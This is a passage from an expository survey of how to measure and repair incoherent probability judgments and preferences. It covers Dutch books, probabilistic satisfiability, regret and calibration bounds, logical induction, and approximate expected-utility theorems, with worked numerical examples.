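Conditional probabilities need more care. The three doctors gave 0.7 and 0.9 for fever given infection, and 1% for the infection itself. The smallest total change that made their judgments coherent was to say that nobody is infected, which is absurd.

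Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, avoid this by weighting each change by the probability of the condition. If qᵢ is a stated conditional probability, xᵢ the repaired one and hᵢ the repaired probability of its condition, they minimize

Σ hᵢ [xᵢ ln(xᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − xᵢ) ln((1 − xᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))]

The measure comes from a logarithmic scoring rule that ignores a conditional forecast when its condition fails, just as a conditional bet is called off. For the doctors, it gives a probability of fever of 0.82 and lowers the infection rate only from 1% to 0.94%. The measure is about 0.0007 for keeping the infection rate at 1% and compromising on fever, and 0.01 for declaring the infection impossible, which seems a much worse repair.

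The measure is also convex in the probabilities of the possible cases, so a search that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck at a poor solution, as it can with the sum of changes. If the solution gives every condition a positive probability, the repaired values are unique. If some conditions get probability zero, the probabilities given those conditions are left undetermined, so Capotorti and colleagues repeat the optimization for those probabilities alone.

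Their score isn't defined for stated probabilities of 0 or 1, so they keep those values fixed where possible. They study the measure's formal properties further in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments* (2010).

### Probabilistic satisfiability

All these repairs search for a probability function, which gives a weight to every possible case. With n propositions, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten propositions can have 1,024 cases, and the 30 simple events in the stock panel can have more than a billion. Logical connections can rule out some cases, but an agent with opinions about 30 logically unrelated propositions has to allow for all of them. The running time of Hess and Levine's method grows slightly faster than the number of cases, so the method is fast for ten propositions but impractical for a hundred.

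Even checking coherence is hard. The probabilistic satisfiability problem is to decide whether any probability function agrees with a given list of statements such as "the probability of A or B is 0.9". George Boole posed a version of it in the nineteenth century, and De Bona and Finger note that others have rediscovered it several times. It can be written as a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of each case, with one equation for each statement and one that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

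Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the problem is NP-complete. This means one can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for many other problems, such as scheduling and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Deciding whether credences are coherent is at least as hard as logical satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some formulas can all be true together. If we give each formula probability 1, the credences are coherent exactly when the formulas can all be true together.

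A solution can be checked quickly, even though writing down all 2ⁿ weights would take too long. If m credences are coherent, some solution gives positive weight to at most m + 1 cases, because the linear program has m + 1 equations and any such program with a solution has one with no more non-zero unknowns than equations. For example, the repaired credences of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.867 need only three cases. So one can prove that 100 credences are coherent by listing at most 101 cases and their weights.

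Nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every incoherent set of credences. Most researchers doubt that one exists, but this is unproven. A Dutch book is short to write down, since it needs only one stake for each credence, but to verify it one has to know that the agent loses in all 2ⁿ cases.

NP-completeness describes the hardest instances, and many others are easier. Finger and De Bona reported an easy-hard-easy pattern in randomly generated problems. When there are few logical constraints, nearly all the problems have a solution and the algorithm finds one quickly. When there are many, nearly all the problems are contradictory and the algorithm quickly detects it. The slow problems are in between, where a small change in the number of constraints can make a solution likely or unlikely. An expert's opinions aren't random, so it's hard to know where in this pattern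 they would fall.

### Column generation

Column generation is a way to solve a linear program without listing all its unknowns. It starts with a few unknowns and finds the best solution that uses only those. It then looks for an unlisted unknown that would improve the solution, adds it and solves again. The name comes from the table of coefficients, in which each unknown has its own column.

The judge in the earlier example assigns 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.9 to "A or B". If distance is the sum of changes and only two cases are included at first, "A alone" and "neither", the smallest total change is 0.7. The dual program gives the gambler's matching bets, each with a $1 stake. The gambler buys a bet on A from the judge, sells the judge bets on B and on "A or B", and earns 70 cents in both cases.

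Next we find this gambler's worst case. If B happens alone, the gambler loses $1.30, so we add that case to the list. The smallest total change falls to 0.1, and the new bets are to buy A, buy B and sell "A or B". These bets earn 10 cents in each of the three listed cases and $1.10 in the remaining case, where A and B both happen. No case is worse for the gambler than those listed, so the bets are a true Dutch book and the distance to coherence is exactly 0.1.

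In this example, the method skipped one case out of four. With 30 propositions there are about a billion cases, and it may skip nearly all of them. It still has to find the gambler's worst case, which is an NP-hard problem, but good general-purpose solvers often handle it well. De Bona and Finger say that column generation can deal with large problems.

Memory can limit these repairs as well as time. In *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, Baioletti and Capotorti (2023) repair conditional probabilities with mixed integer programming, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their method's memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas they say that methods based on probabilistic satisfiability need exponential memory.

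### Repairing a few credences at a time

Another approach is to aim for only partial coherence. Predd and colleagues divide the forecasts into small groups, each containing either an event and its negation or a compound event and its two parts. They project each group in turn onto its own coherent set, and repeat the process until the numbers converge. No group has more than three events, so each projection is as easy as the one worked by hand above.

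Each step is a projection, so it can't make the Brier score worse, and an agent can stop at any point and keep any improvement made so far.

The numbers settled within ten passes on all five panels. Combining the 1,598 stock forecasts took about 10 seconds on a 1 GHz computer, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's original algorithm. Very little accuracy was lost. When Predd and colleagues repaired each stock judge's forecasts separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for an exact calculation.

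However, credences can be coherent within every small group and incoherent overall. Suppose a detective gives each of three suspects a 0.5 chance of being guilty, and gives each pair zero chance of both being guilty. The credences about any two suspects are coherent, since the culprit could be one or the other, but the three chances add up to 1.5. If a gambler sells the detective a $1 bet on each suspect for 50 cents and buys a $1 bet on each pair for nothing, the detective is certain to lose at least 50 cents. Using larger groups would reveal this error but slow the projections.

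### What a bounded agent can know about its own incoherence

Computing an agent's exact degree of incoherence is at least as hard as deciding whether it is zero, and even a rough estimate can be intractable. Suppose an agent is certain of each formula in a long list, and measure its distance to coherence by the smallest total change in its credences that would make them coherent. If the formulas can all be true together, the distance is 0. If they can't, every truth assignment makes at least one of them false. The expected number of false formulas is then at least 1 under any probability function, so the agent's credences must fall by at least 1 in total. A method that always estimated this distance to within 0.4 could distinguish the two cases and would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

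An agent with limited computing power can still be coherent. It could imagine one complete case in detail and be certain of everything in it, which would take little computation but would be absurd. More sensibly, it could derive all its credences from a short list of weighted cases, as a simple statistical model does. Coherence is harder to achieve when the agent gets its credences from separate sources, such as testimony, data and memory, and wants to respect them all. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can make every such collection coherent, so such an agent can't avoid some incoherence in practice.

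Such an agent can still find bounds on its incoherence, or gradually reduce its errors by learning from outcomes. Any Dutch book it finds among a few of its credences gives a lower bound on the sum-of-changes distance, provided that no stake exceeds $1. Any coherent credences it can write down give an upper bound. For the detective, checking groups of three credences gives a lower bound of 0, while lowering each suspect's chance to 1/3 shows that the distance is at most 0.5. Only someone who considers all three suspects together will find that the distance is exactly 0.5.

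## Coherence in the long run through regret minimization and calibration

An agent that can't compute coherent credences may still be able to limit its losses from incoherence over time. Suppose a gambler can win at most $200 from the agent in 10,000 rounds and at most $2,000 in a million. The maximum total loss grows, but the maximum average loss per round falls from 2 cents to 0.2 cents. This kind of guarantee requires only that the average loss go to zero, so the agent can still be incoherent in every round.

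### Regret

Suppose N experts each recommend an action in every round, and every action turns out to have a loss between 0 and 1. A learner divides its stake among the experts, so its loss is a weighted average of theirs. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight.

The multiplicative-weights algorithm keeps regret low by moving weight away from experts that do badly:

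1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow the experts in proportion to their weights.
3. After the round, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

To bound the regret, we track the total weight, which starts at N. After T rounds it is at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding implies that a round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If the learner's total loss is L, then e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

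L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the regret at most √(T ln N / 2).

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. Here η is about 0.043, so the maximum loss of 1 in a round reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm. It grows slowly with the number of experts, rising only to 186 with 1,000 experts.

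An agent using this algorithm can limit what a gambler wins from it by including an expert that refuses every bet. If the agent never gains or loses more than 50 cents in a round, it can't be more than $107 down after 10,000 rounds, even if the other nine experts accept a Dutch book every time.

However, regret compares the learner only with its own experts. Suppose one expert always gives credence 0.6 to both rain and no rain, and another always gives 0.7 to both. The learner announces the weighted average of their credences, and its loss is half the Brier score. Its regret per round goes to zero, but its two credences always sum to more than 1.2. A gambler can therefore win more than 20 cents from it every day with $1 stakes.

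Adding a third expert with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 solves the problem, because it is more accurate than the other two every day, whether or not it rains. The learner starts at 0.6 and 0.6, the average of the three. After 10,000 days its credences are about 0.505 each, and its guaranteed loss has fallen from 20 cents to about one cent, the same as Ann's. The loss never reaches zero because the incoherent experts always keep some weight. The same method works for any incoherent expert, provided someone computes its nearest coherent credences, which are more accurate in every case.

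### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast it uses. The usual measure of calibration error is

Σₚ |m(p) − p·n(p)|

where n(p) is the number of days with forecast p and m(p) is the number of those days on which it rained. If a forecaster says 0.7 on 100 days and it rains on 60 of them, these days contribute 10 to the error.

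A gambler can also exploit miscalibration. A gambler who sold the forecaster a $1 bet on rain for 70 cents on each of those days would collect $70 and pay out $60. The calibration error is the most a gambler could have won with stakes of at most $1 that depended only on the forecast. Unlike a Dutch book, these bets can lose money on any particular day, and the gambler must know which forecasts are too high and which are too low.

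Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run for any sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that the paper was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

The forecaster has to randomize. Otherwise an adversary could make it rain whenever the forecast was 0.5 or less and keep it dry whenever the forecast was higher, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 0.5. In the theorem, the adversary may know the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not today's random draw.

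Hart found a short proof in 1995. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. It can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error per day, and chance variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T) in expectation. After T = N³ days the second bound is also 1/(2N), so the expected error is at most 1/N.

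A real forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. But in a finite game where both sides may randomize, the minimax theorem implies that a player with a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single strategy that does as well against all of them. So some forecasting strategy has an expected error of at most 0.1 per day after 1,000 days and 0.01 after a million, against any adversary. Hart's proof doesn't construct such a strategy, but other proofs do.

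### How fast the error can shrink

In Hart's proof, the total calibration error grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Nobody improved on this exponent until Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, lowered it by a small unspecified amount. Their proof uses a game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or minus sign there. The second player tries to leave as few signs as possible, and may also erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right.

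Each sign represents a forecast with a leftover error. A plus means it has rained too often on days with that forecast. If today's chance of rain is lower than that forecast, the forecaster can repeat the forecast to reduce some of the excess, which is why the second player may erase plus signs to the right. A strategy that leaves fewer signs gives a lower calibration error.

This result also relied on the minimax theorem and gave no efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as T^(7/2). That is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but a million rounds would take more than 10²¹ steps. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors,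 this lowers the bound for a million rounds by about 5%. Dagan and colleagues also showed that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389, so the best possible exponent is still unknown.

Part of the difficulty comes from how calibration error is measured. If a forecaster says 0.5 on 1,000 days and it rains on 500 of them, the calibration error is zero. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, no forecast repeats and the error jumps to about 500. Researchers have therefore proposed continuous measures. The smooth calibration error is the most a gambler could have won with stakes that vary only gradually with the forecast. The calibration distance is the smallest total change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated.

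The continuous measures allow much better guarantees. Qiao and Zheng proved in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) that a forecaster can keep the calibration distance to order √T. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple method that keeps the distance to at most $2\sqrt{T}+1$ without randomizing. Over 10,000 days, this bound is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast. Ji and Gu proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) that no forecaster can improve on the order √T for either measure.

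A series of fair coin tosses is not enough to prove this. The number of heads typically differs from half the tosses by around √T, but after too many heads, a forecaster can say slightly more than 0.5 until its forecasts catch up with the results. Ji and Gu's adversary makes this correction harder by raising the chance of heads after an excess of heads. The correction also shows a weakness of calibration as a standard, because with a fair coin the forecaster improves its record by announcing chances it knows are wrong.

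### Coherence without calibration, and the reverse

Suppose a forecaster in a desert gives rain a credence of 0.9 and no rain 0.1 every day, although it rains on only one day in ten. The credences are coherent every day, so no Dutch book is possible. A gambler who notices the pattern can still sell the forecaster a daily bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price of 90 cents, and earn an average of 80 cents a day.

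A forecaster can also be calibrated about each proposition and incoherent every day. Suppose it rains on alternate days. The forecaster always gives rain a credence of 0.5, but gives "no rain" a credence of 0 on rainy days and 1 on dry days. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the two credences sum to 0.5 on rainy days and 1.5 on dry days, so a gambler with stakes of $1 can guarantee a profit of 50 cents every day.

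This can't happen if the forecaster is calibrated about its whole list of credences at once. On the days when it announces a particular list q, the frequencies with which the propositions are true form an average of truth-value points, so they are coherent. The gaps between q and these frequencies therefore add up to at least the sum-of-changes distance from q to coherence, which equals the guaranteed loss at stakes of up to $1. If the average calibration error for whole lists goes to zero, so must the average guaranteed loss.

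The drawback is that ten credences, each rounded to one decimal place, can form about 26 billion different lists, most of which will never come up twice.

Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Dagan and colleagues give the example of a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. Forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as forecasting each day correctly.

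### Logical induction

Coherence is especially hard to achieve in mathematics, because it requires certainty about every theorem, including those nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaces the ban on Dutch books with a weaker condition about the long run.

"Logical Induction" treats the agent's credences as prices in a market. On day n, a share in a mathematical sentence costs the agent's credence in that sentence, in dollars, and it pays $1 if the sentence is true. A slow process publishes proven theorems. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, and its running time on day n may grow only polynomially with n.

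A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise there might be no workable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders would profit by buying it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and by selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false.

We value a trader's holdings in every case that the theorems published so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible loss would stop growing once the proof appeared, and from then on it would gain 50 cents a day. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

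Garrabrant and colleagues build such a market from two parts. One part goes through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines more and more of them into a single trader. The other part searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the outcome. Its total gain therefore stays below $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

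This market is incoherent every day because it gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero. Infinitely many tautologies therefore have a price of zero, and a gambler could buy one for nothing and be sure of receiving a dollar. The criterion permits this because it rules out only unlimited gains.

The incoherence disappears in the limit, where the prices obey the axioms of probability. If a price moved back and forth between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must converge. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" must equal the sum of their limiting prices, or a trader could profit from the difference every day.

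Prices also become sensible before the relevant proofs appear. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

These results don't limit how incoherent the market can be on day 1,000. Its prices could be absurd for the first million days, since a trader can make only a finite gain from a finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can take any theorem and any price below $1 and calculate a date after which the theorem will stay above that price. Such a program could be used to test whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence. A sentence that can't be proved has a limiting price below $1, so it would eventually be below one of these prices after the calculated date, whereas a theorem never would.

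The running time is also unspecified, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies a gap in the theory, which lacks effective estimates of the computation required. A learner using multiplicative weights, by contrast, can calculate its regret bound before the first round.

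### Learning which options to choose

Logical induction concerns credences. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a related theory for choices. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns only the reward of the option it picked. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. There are two requirements:

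- In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent can take either a known payment x, which varies from round to round, or the value of a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. Its promises are always accurate, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, this hypothesis will do better than it promised, so in the limit the estimates must also be at least 0.5.

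Because the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must actually earn the larger of x and 0.5. To do this, it must almost always choose the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5. By similar reasoning, an agent that can always refuse to bet learns to avoid Dutch books.

This standard differs from low regret when the rewards depend on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that always chooses A has a regret of 0.5 per round, because B would have paid 1 each time. But whenever the agent tries B, it gets nothing. Under the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, only rewards the agent has received count, so the agent may keep choosing A, which seems right.

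Like logical induction, the theory describes what happens in the limit. It doesn't give the odds at which to bet today on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could settle those odds in practice.

### Reducing incoherence by computation

Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In response, Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and measure how incoherent it is. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2, so for a ticket that pays this digit in dollars, the neutral rate of incoherence is the gap between the agent's price and $2.

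Seidenfeld and colleagues' main example is the number 2/π, the chance that a random point in a circle falls inside the largest square that fits in it. Suppose an agent initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It would price a ticket worth 2/π dollars at 50 cents, which is 13.7 cents too low. A computer then draws random points in the circle, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule on whether each point lands in the square. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the rate of incoherence almost surely goes to zero.

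After 10,000 points, the price would typically be off by about half a cent. The error shrinks at a known but slow rate, becoming ten times smaller with a hundred times as many points. In one version of the example, 10¹⁶ points make the agent at least 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2. The method also works only for quantities that one can estimate by random sampling, so it would not help with Goldbach's conjecture.

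## When preferences that nearly obey the axioms have a nearby expected utility

Credences are numbers, so one can directly compute how far they are from coherent ones. For preferences over lotteries, one first needs a utility function that represents them, and can then measure how far it is from an expected utility function. Chambers and Echenique prove that this distance is small if the agent violates one axiom only slightly.

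### The Allais choices

The lotteries below are variants of an example by Maurice Allais. Each pays nothing if the prize isn't won.

| Lottery | Prize | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 80% |
| B | $3,000 | 100% |
| C | $4,000 | 20% |
| D | $3,000 | 25% |

When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered these choices in 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds, 80% of people preferred B to A and 65% preferred C to D. No expected-utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring B to A means u($3,000) is more than 0.8 × u($4,000), and preferring C to D means it is less than that. These preferences also violate the independence axiom. C is a 25% chance of playing A, and D is a 25% chance of playing B, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

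Chambers and Echenique use cumulative prospect theory to show how small this violation can be. In this theory, a chance p of winning $x is worth g(p)w(x), where g overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. They take w(x) = x^0.54 and a version of g that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated in 1996. If $3,000 for sure is worth 1, then A is worth 0.82, C is worth 0.293 and D is worth 0.291, which reproduces the Allais pattern. If D offered a 27% chance instead of 25%, it would be worth 0.306, and the agent would prefer it to C. Changing one mixing weight by 0.02 therefore makes the agent's preferences over these four lotteries consistent with independence.

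Other lotteries need a larger change. The same agent finds $3,000 for sure as good as a 93.7% chance of $4,000. If the agent obeyed independence, halving both chances would leave it indifferent between a 50% chance of $3,000 and a 46.8% chance of $4,000. In the model, the 50% chance of $3,000 is only as good as a 40.3% chance of $4,000, an error of 0.066. A theorem about the agent's whole preference relation needs a bound on the error that holds for every lottery.

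### Approximate reduction of compound lotteries

As in the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, let u(p) be the chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery p. Under exact independence, the u-value of a mixture is the average of the u-values of its parts. Chambers and Echenique's axiom of ε-reduction of compound lotteries is that this holds with an error below ε:

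|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − λu(p) − (1 − λ)u(q)| < ε

for all lotteries p and q and every mixing weight λ. An experimenter can measure the error, because standard methods already elicit such indifferences from lists of choices. For the prospect-theory agent, ε must be at least 0.066.

Theorem 1 also assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes, and that a higher chance of the best prize instead of the worst is always better. There is then an expected-utility function ℓ that agrees with u on every sure prize and satisfies

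|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε

for any lottery p with k possible prizes, where k is at least 2. If there are n prizes altogether, the gap is always below (n − 1)ε. Many experiments use lotteries with only two or three prizes, for which the gap is below ε or 2ε.

The proof defines ℓ(p) as the probability-weighted average of the prizes' u-values. One can build a lottery with k prizes in k − 1 steps by mixing two prizes in the first step and adding one more in each later step. By ε-reduction, each step adds an error of less than ε.

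A converse also holds. Suppose u represents the agent's preferences, ℓ is an expected-utility function, both run from 0 to 1, and they differ by less than ε everywhere. Then the agent satisfies reduction with an error below 4ε. If u is the function defined by equivalent chances, the error is below 2ε, because the mixture's u-value is within ε of its ℓ-value, its ℓ-value is the average of the ℓ-values of its parts, and each of those is within ε of that part's u-value.

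### What gives the gap a meaning

Setting the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1 is not enough to make the gap between the u-values and expected utility meaningful. Squaring every u-value would preserve both endpoints and the agent's preferences, but a 50% chance of the best prize would then have a value of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Even an agent that obeyed every axiom would therefore appear to be 0.25 away from expected utility.

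Equivalent chances solve this problem because one of the agent's own indifferences fixes each value in between. A gap of 0.04 then means that ℓ's value for a lottery is off by a four-percentage-point chance of the best prize. Chambers and Echenique also plot g(p) against p for prospect theory and find differences of up to 0.1, but the plot uses a different scale from their proof. On the equivalent-chance scale, a chance p of the best prize has value p by definition, so the differences appear only in lotteries with intermediate prizes, such as the 50% chance of $3,000.

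### Approximate independence

Theorem 2 relaxes the independence axiom itself. Under ε-independence, if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then for any third lottery r and mixing weight α there is another weight α′, less than ε away, such that the agent is indifferent between

αp + (1 − α)r and α′q + (1 − α′)r.

With n prizes, the gap between u and ℓ is then below n²ε. (The statement of the theorem omits the assumption that a higher chance of the best prize is better, but the proof uses it.)

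With ε = 0.02 and three prizes, the limits are 0.04 from Theorem 1 and 0.18 from Theorem 2. With ten prizes they are 0.18 and 2. A limit of 2 is useless, because two functions that run from 0 to 1 can't differ by more than 1.

However, ε-independence implies reduction with an error below 2ε. In a mixture of p and q, we can replace each of them by the equivalent gamble between the best and worst prizes. Each replacement shifts the mixing weight by less than ε. The result is a single gamble between those two prizes, whose chance of the best prize is less than 2ε from the weighted average. With the other assumptions of Theorem 1, the gap is below 2(n − 1)ε, which is 0.36 for ten prizes and ε = 0.02.

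Mixing the prizes in a better order can also reduce the error. With four equally likely prizes, adding one at a time takes three steps and gives an error bound of 3ε. Mixing them in pairs and then mixing the two pairs keeps the error below 2ε, because the average of the errors in the two pairs is below ε and the last step adds less than ε. In general, the error is below ε times the average number of mixing steps that a prize goes through, so more likely prizes should be added last.

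Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, calculated how large this average can get when the order is chosen well. It is 1.67 for three prizes and 3.4 for ten, and it grows roughly like the base-2 logarithm of the number of prizes. Their theorem concerns functions that are nearly convex, but it applies here because both u − ℓ and ℓ − u are nearly convex and equal zero on sure prizes. With ε = 0.02, the limits are:

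| Prizes | Reduction, Theorem 1 | Reduction, best order | Independence, Theorem 2 | Independence, best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 2 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.134 | 200 | 0.269 |

Some logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Suppose an agent values each of 1,024 middling prizes at 0.5 but likes variety, so it adds 0.02 to a lottery's value for every bit of uncertainty about which middling prize it will win. Mixing two lotteries can add at most one bit to their average uncertainty, so no single violation of reduction exceeds 0.02. But an even lottery over all 1,024 prizes has ten bits of uncertainty, so the agent values it at 0.7, while the expected utility ℓ gives it 0.5.

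ε-independence is also stricter than it looks. Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q, and let the third lottery r be q itself. Mixing q with q gives q whatever the weights are, so any mixture of p and q must be exactly as good as q, however large ε is. The prospect-theory agent violates this. It values $3,000 for sure and a 93.7% chance of $4,000 equally, but it values an even mixture of the two like a 92.8% chance of $4,000. No ε therefore makes Theorem 2 apply to this agent, although the same mixture violates reduction by only 0.009. Reduction is the better axiom to relax, even though independence is the more famous one.

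An experiment yields only a finite set of choices, so Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, instead measure how far such a set is from expected utility.

### When the probabilities are not given

In many decisions nobody knows the odds, and the agent chooses among acts that pay different amounts in different states of the world. Chambers and Echenique measure these payoffs in utility, or in dollars for an agent that is risk neutral when it knows the odds. Let u(x) be the sure payment that the agent finds exactly as good as the act x. For an expected-utility maximizer, u(x) is the average of x's payoffs, weighted by the agent's subjective probabilities.

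Approximate independence now means that for any acts x and y,

|u(½x + ½y) − ½u(x) − ½u(y)| ≤ φ(x, y)

where φ limits the size of the violation and may depend on the acts. Theorem 3 assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that more money is better, and that

φ(x, y) + φ(2x, 2y)/2 + φ(4x, 4y)/4 + … ≤ Θ

for all x and y. Some expected-utility function v then lies within Θ of u for every act.

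The proof repeatedly doubles the stakes. The act x is halfway between 2x and 0, so u(x) and u(2x)/2 differ by at most φ(2x, 0). Similarly, u(2x)/2 and u(4x)/4 differ by at most φ(4x, 0)/2. The sum of these differences is finite, so u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converges to a limit v(x) within Θ of u(x). The condition also implies that φ(2ⁿx, 2ⁿy)/2ⁿ tends to zero, so v satisfies independence exactly.

If no violation exceeds ε, the sum is at most ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε, so the gap is at most 2ε. This bound holds for any number of states. With lotteries, the number of prizes matters because probabilities can't exceed 1, which rules out doubling indefinitely.

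Maxmin expected utility fails the condition. A maxmin agent considers a range of probabilities and values each act by its lowest expected payoff. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is then worth $40 to the agent, and so is a bet that pays $100 if it stays dry. Half of each bet together pays $50 whatever the weather, so the agent values the mixture at $50. This is $10 more than the average value of the two bets, so the violation is $10. Doubling the stakes doubles the violation, so every term in the sum is $10 and the sum is infinite.

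In this case no expected-utility function stays within a fixed distance of u. With a 0.5 probability of rain, expected utility overvalues the $100 bet on rain by $10 and a $1 million bet by $100,000. Chambers and Echenique prove that any agent whose preferences don't change when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number either fails the condition or maximizes expected utility exactly. But the approximation can still be useful over a limited range of payoffs. If all payoffs are between $0 and $100, expected utility is at most $10 off for the maxmin agent.

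The smooth ambiguity model, another popular account of choice without known odds, can satisfy the condition. The agent calculates the expected payoff z under each probability function it considers possible, applies a function f to each z, and averages the results. Chambers and Echenique look at f(z) = z − e^(−z), which makes the agent dislike ambiguity. The difference between this model and expected utility with the averaged probabilities is the average of e^(−z), which is at most 1. If the expected payoff is at least 10 under every probability function, the difference is below 0.00005. But the bound of 1 is useless for an act worth 0.5, because the possible error is larger than the act's value.

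Whether a global approximation exists therefore depends on the agent's valuations at large stakes. The limit v(x) depends only on how the agent values enormously scaled-up versions of x, which few experimenters can afford to offer. A person who is nearly consistent over bets of a few dollars could still have no expected-utility function within a fixed distance of their valuations.

### Credences that are almost additive

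The corresponding result for credences is older. Suppose an agent has a credence in every event formed from a finite list of cases, with credence 0 in the impossible event and 1 in the certain event. For any two events A and B that can't both happen, its credence in "A or B" is within ε of the sum of its credences in A and in B. We could try to approximate its credence in an event by adding up its credences in the single cases that make up the event. With 1,000 cases, that sum could be off by as much as 999ε.

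Kalton and Roberts proved a much better bound in 1983. There is always an additive function within Kε of every credence, where K is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of cases. They showed that K is at most 44.5. Later work lowered this bound to 38.8, and Ho and Kania (2026), in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant*, lowered it to 18.70835.

To see why the error bound doesn't depend on the number of cases, let M be the largest error of the best additive approximation, and suppose that 300 events each have a credence that exceeds the approximation by M. We cut each event into four parts and reassemble the 1,200 parts into 100 larger events of 12 parts each. This takes 900 cuts and 1,100 joins, each of which changes the total error by at most ε, so the new events have a total error of at least 300M − 2,000ε. Since no event can have an error above M, this total is also at most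 100M. Therefore 300M − 2,000ε is at most 100M, and M is at most 10ε.

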